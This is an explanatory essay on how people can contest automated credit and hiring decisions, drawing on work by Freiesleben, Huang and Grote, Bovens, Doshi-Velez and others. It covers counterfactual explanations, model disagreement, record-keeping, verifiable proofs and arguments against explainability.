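- The actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ stands for the features in the bank's records.

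A bank may approve an applicant with a 92% chance of repaying, who then loses her job and defaults. The approval was epistemically correct, because the bank accepted this level of risk, but normatively incorrect, because she did not repay. The bank's actual decision can also differ from the epistemically correct one if the model estimates the probability badly, the records are wrong, or both.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

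| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether she would repay | Relevant facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank misjudged what her features warrant | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some similar set of features | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
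| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar set of features | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The lower two levels are weak grounds for contesting a decision because most models make some errors. A decision about one person can still be correct even if the model made an error about a similar person.

### Why explanations point to errors nearby

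Legal scholars Selbst and Barocas proposed in 2018 that people could contest decisions by comparing explanations with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a conflict between the two with a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 in credit but would have approved her for 1,382. Such similar applications should normally get the same decision, so the model seems to be wrong about one of them. But the applicant can't tell whether the mistake is her refusal or the approval she would have received for the larger amount.

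To show that this problem is general, the researchers assume that the person's intuition is correct and construct cases where the decision is still right. Their example has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability of a good outcome. The threshold is 0.5. The model doubles the feature up to 0.5 and then goes wrong in the other direction, falling back towards zero. For lending, this gives:

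| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

An applicant refused at 0.20 receives the counterfactual that she would have been approved at 0.26. She reasonably objects that the two cases are nearly the same. However, her refusal is correct, and the error she has found is the approval at 0.26.

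For someone at 0.60, LIME shows that a higher value lowers the model's estimate, although the true chance of repaying rises. The model's probabilities near 0.60 are therefore wrong, yet every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is right. LIME supports the conclusion about the probabilities only if it fits the model closely, because a poor fit could also give a weight the wrong sign.

Anchors have the same limitation. An anchor at 0.55 might show that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The bank should refuse anyone below 0.5, so the anchor exposes mistakes such as the approval at 0.49, but the approval at 0.55 is still correct.

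Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender can properly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes may go with irregular self-employment and a lower chance of repayment.

These results concern mistakes in predicting whether someone will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, such as discrimination, for which a counterfactual can be much stronger evidence. Huang and Grote argue that if a person would have been accepted had only their race been different, that can be enough to demand a reversal, even if a smaller change to some other feature would also have worked or race was not the main reason.

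To contest a decision, a person often needs other facts besides the counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring for low-skill service jobs. The counterfactual "With a better test result, you would have got an interview" would establish that the test mattered. Behm would also have to show that his condition caused the bad result and had little bearing on his ability to do the job. His earlier job reports could help with that, but another candidate given the same explanation might not have any.

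### Three kinds of evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains ten models on the same past loans by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random starting point. All ten perform well enough for the bank to use, but three would approve the applicant and seven would refuse her. If refusal is the epistemically correct decision, three of the models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, seven are wrong. At least 30% of them therefore misjudge her:

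chance of error ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) ≈ min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

This is the chance that a model drawn at random from the bank's procedure gets her case wrong, not the probability that this particular refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, the bank's model is one of the seven that got it right. The figure does show that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which the bank would find hard to defend unless it has a good reason to prefer the one it used.

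The bound assumes that the data about her are correct, and ten models give only a rough estimate of it. If three out of ten approve, the true share of approving models could be from about 7% to 65%, while 30 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 21% to 40%. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a refusal is right, because all ten may make the same mistake if the past data understate how often self-employed people repay. Three approvals out of ten seem enough to trigger a review, but a bank could reasonably say that they are too few to overturn the decision.

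Decisions based on wrong feature values are simpler to contest. Suppose the bank's records show a debt of 10, but the applicant has paid off a loan of 6 and owes only 4. With the corrected debt and her income of 30, the loan formula gives her a score of 0.5 instead of 0.2, and she qualifies. She is assuming that the model is right when it has the right data, which the bank can hardly deny while it relies on the model. But correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If she actually owed 7, she would score 0.35, and the bank would still refuse her.

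A counterfactual explanation might reveal the error, but only if it happens to mention her debt. If the bank tells her that a debt of 4 would have been enough, she will notice that she owes exactly that. If it tells her that an income of 45 would have been enough, she learns nothing about the mistake. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of a miscalculated or outdated debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that the bank would do better to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

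The remaining kind of evidence is relevant facts that the model has no input for. The applicant may have a signed contract for a job that pays 50 and starts next month. A student flagged by cheating-detection software may have early drafts and a version history of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. It shows that the model's features were too narrow a basis for the decision, not that the model handled them incorrectly.

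Their justification is the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence. They also give a proof that decisions based on more features produce no more mistakes on average than decisions based on fewer, if the probabilities are exact in both cases. This holds for the number of mistakes when the threshold is 50%, which treats wrongly approving and wrongly refusing someone as equally bad. A bank with a threshold of 90% treats a default as nine times as costly as turning away a good customer. For that bank, extra evidence can increase the number of mistakes but not their total expected cost.

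Explanations can help people see which facts a model has left out. In an example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that a man, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. The link is generally plausible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. The explanation gave him a specific reason to contest, but he needed medical knowledge to see why it was wrong in his case.

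### How people could get this evidence

The applicant can't collect most of this evidence without the bank's help. Together, the two papers suggest these remedies:

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the data used | A wrong income or debt | It doesn't show whether the error changed the result |
| What-if queries | Whether a correction, or a change of sex or race, would change the result | Privacy and trade secrets limit the number of queries |
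| A report on how equally good models decide | Whether the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice of model | The bank has to train and check more models |
| Human review with new evidence | Facts that the model ignored | The applicant has to persuade the reviewer |

What-if access lets the applicant choose a limited number of altered applications and see the model's output for each. In the version Freiesleben and colleagues propose, she receives the model's numerical estimate. A bank that wanted to keep its formula secret might return only approvals and refusals, since three numerical answers would reveal all the weights.

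Huang and Grote similarly want people to be able to test several counterfactuals of their own choosing. This makes it harder for a bank to hide an embarrassing counterfactual behind a harmless one. It also lets people use what they know about themselves. Behm could ask about the personality test, for instance, instead of being told that a doctorate would have got him the job.

A person with only a few queries may still miss discrimination, because features can matter in combination. An employer's model might reject a Black woman and also reject otherwise identical applications from a white woman and a Black man, but accept one from a white man. Testing race and sex separately would show nothing. With k features that the employer must not use, and one alternative value for each, there are

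2ᵏ − 1

combinations to test. That is 3 for two features and 31 for five.

Most people also don't know which questions are worth asking. Huang and Grote compare such people to a patient who knows all about her own life but can't tell which part is causing her headaches. They take up the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's proposal to provide case workers, who would know the law, the field and earlier disputes. A case worker who learned of Behm's diagnosis could suggest checking what effect the personality test had.

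A loan officer who reviews a decision using only the same score and data has little basis for changing it. The reviewer needs to be able to consider the applicant's new job contract and to change the result. The bank usually has no model that includes this fact, so the applicant has to explain why it makes her more likely to repay, and the two sides may negotiate.

Freiesleben and colleagues say EU data protection law arguably already gives people rights to all of these remedies. They accept that the remedies cost money, but suggest that an organisation that can't support contestation should perhaps not automate the decision. Huang and Grote are more cautious and leave open how much cost is tolerable. They also warn that people who understand a model can adjust their applications to suit it, which may mainly benefit those who are already well off.

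The two papers also differ on how willing banks would be to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a successful challenge benefits both sides. Huang and Grote expect conflict, because a bank that admits an error may lose trust or face claims for damages. Banks seem more likely to cooperate when the challenge concerns an outdated debt record than when it concerns discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides are in conflict.

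### Finding out who is responsible

A successful challenge gets the applicant her loan, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. Someone may have entered her debt incorrectly, a supplier may have changed the model, or a committee may have set an unreasonable threshold. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders can't easily tell who did what.

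A forum can assign responsibility within an organisation in four ways. It can hold the whole organisation liable, which avoids the question of who did what. It can hold the person at the top responsible and leave that person to deal with subordinates. It can treat every member as answerable for everything, which Bovens considers fair only in special cases such as small cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this the most morally adequate approach, but it requires the most detailed evidence about who did what.

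That evidence is often missing for AI systems. Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an automated decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions controlled by several organisations. The organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the information to do so. Companies that use an AI service commonly log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing steps that shaped the result.

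Suppose an applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 10. The original formula gives her a score of 0.5, so she qualifies. In September, the supplier updates the model to deduct 0.06 instead of 0.05 for each thousand euros of debt above 8. Her debt is 2 thousand above that level, so her score falls by 0.02 to 0.48 and the bank refuses her. By the time she complains, the supplier has replaced the model again. If nobody kept the September version, the bank can only explain the current model, which didn't produce her score. It also can't show whether the refusal resulted from the supplier's update or from its own threshold.

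To reconstruct the refusal, an investigator would need her data as the bank recorded it, the exact model version, the threshold in force that day, any rules applied after the model, and a note of what the loan officer did. The investigator would also need a change log showing who approved the update and why. The supplier and the bank each hold some of these records, so their contract or the law has to specify who keeps which records and who must hand them over.

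Organisations have to plan for this. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that a doctor can often reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis later, whereas an AI system stores nothing about its decisions unless someone designs it to. They recommend storing the data from each decision so that investigators can rerun it. If records are missing, courts can already draw conclusions against the party that should have been able to provide the information, or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping.

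### Proving that the same rule applied to everyone

Even a complete log is only useful if nobody has altered it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that methods for governing human decisions don't transfer well to computers. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes a technical remedy that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, as ExpProof does to verify LIME explanations. These tools produce logs whose integrity anyone can check, and they can guarantee that an organisation made all its decisions under the same policy.

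For the bank, this could work as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its formula and threshold before it considers any applications.
2. For each application, it records a commitment to the data and the decision.
3. It adds a proof that the committed formula, applied to the committed data, gives that decision.
4. The applicant or a supervisor checks the proof without seeing the formula.

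If a manager secretly raised the threshold for one applicant, the bank could not produce a valid proof for her refusal. An explanation can't offer this assurance, because the bank could correctly explain the official formula after using a different one. But, as with ExpProof, the bank could still produce a valid proof if the formula were discriminatory or her debt figure were wrong. Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, another talk abstract, therefore presents such proofs as evidence for political, legal or social oversight. A supervisor would still have to judge whether the formula is acceptable, and might need to see it to do so.

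### Explanations, statistics and guarantees

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare three ways to hold AI systems accountable:

| Tool | Works well when | Can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Nobody can fully specify the goal in advance, and inputs may be wrong | Reveal subtle patterns that appear only across many cases |
| Statistical evidence | People can define good outcomes precisely and can wait for some bad ones to happen | Assign blame for one particular decision |
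| Theoretical guarantee | People can specify both the problem and the solution formally, as in vote counting | Cover the many situations that are too messy to formalise |

A guarantee that a decision followed the right procedure can replace an explanation. In a lottery, nobody can give a meaningful reason why a particular ticket won, but the draw is fair if it followed the right procedure. A bank can prove that it followed its rule for a loan, but it can't prove that it lent "to people who deserve it", because that standard has no formal definition.

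The tools can also work together. In some areas of American law, including employment and housing, a decision-maker must explain itself if statistics show that its process disproportionately excludes a race or gender. A person who couldn't have shown bias from her own case can then benefit from the evidence about the group.

Sometimes responsibility needs no explanation. Under strict liability, someone who causes an injury has to pay for it, whether or not they acted wrongly. American product liability law applies this rule to badly designed products, so an injured person doesn't have to find out how the manufacturer chose the design. The manufacturer has more expertise and money for testing, and strict liability gives it a reason to use them. Strict liability would suit a faulty medical device better than a refused loan, because a refusal counts as a harm here only if it was wrong, and somebody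 has to establish that.

### Is explanation necessary?

Some philosophers think people should ask for explanations much less often. Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability is usually a means to ends such as justified trust or non-discrimination, and that people who treat it as the goal overlook other ways to achieve those ends. If a bank's model predicts repayment reliably, people have reason to believe its outputs even if nobody can follow its calculations. An investigator concerned about discrimination can compare outcomes across groups and examine the training data.

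Evidence from audits supports Krishnan on discrimination between groups, because testing a model directly is usually more informative than explaining it. Buijsman (2023) reviews four sceptical arguments in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, and the one about discrimination fares best. Buijsman agrees that finding discrimination doesn't strictly require explanations, but adds that fairness tests may miss some problems.

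Buijsman objects to relying on reliability mainly because it concerns the model as a whole. A generally accurate model may do badly on unusual cases. Software can flag such cases, but it can't show which of them the model handled sensibly. Knowing the model's reasons might help. Buijsman accepts that whether people spot more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question. The experiments so far are not very encouraging, since seeing a model's weights made people worse at noticing its large errors.

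The philosopher Alex John London draws a comparison with medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and where trials are better evidence for a treatment than a plausible theory. Buijsman replies by distinguishing a treatment from the decision to use it. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still explain why she prescribed it to this patient, and a model that makes diagnoses has taken over that part of her job.

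Scott Robbins argues that people can only use an explanation to control a model if they know which reasons are acceptable, and that if they know this, they could write the rules themselves and do without machine learning. But people can often judge a decision without being able to write down a rule for making it. As Buijsman points out, most of us can recognise a bad driver, yet nobody could turn that ability into a complete set of instructions.

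Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma worry about a regress, because a tool that explains a black box needs checking too. This is a serious problem for surrogate models. Buijsman answers that it doesn't affect every method, since a counterfactual correctly identifies a change that would alter the output.

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that explanations for end-users don't fulfil three of the four purposes of giving reasons in law: better decisions, due process and respect for human agency. Having to give reasons makes judges think more carefully, because colleagues and higher courts will read them, but this pressure doesn't affect a model. The people who design and approve the model can feel pressure to justify it, though Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think this effect is probably small and call for more research on it. Explanations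 are good at the fourth purpose, which is strengthening the decision-maker's authority, and that can be dangerous if the decision is wrong. The Dublin experiment on court rulings fits this concern, since even a general account of how the AI worked made people less inclined to appeal.

Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need information to speak up for themselves, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Huang and Grote argue similarly against having independent institutions certify models instead, because this would leave individuals with no role. A certificate that a model is 95% accurate gives every applicant the same assurance, so an applicant who believes she is among the 5% it gets wrong can't use it to prove her case. Krishnan's alternatives don't help her much either. But much of the evidence that would help her, such as a corrected debt record or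 a new job contract, isn't an explanation of the model.
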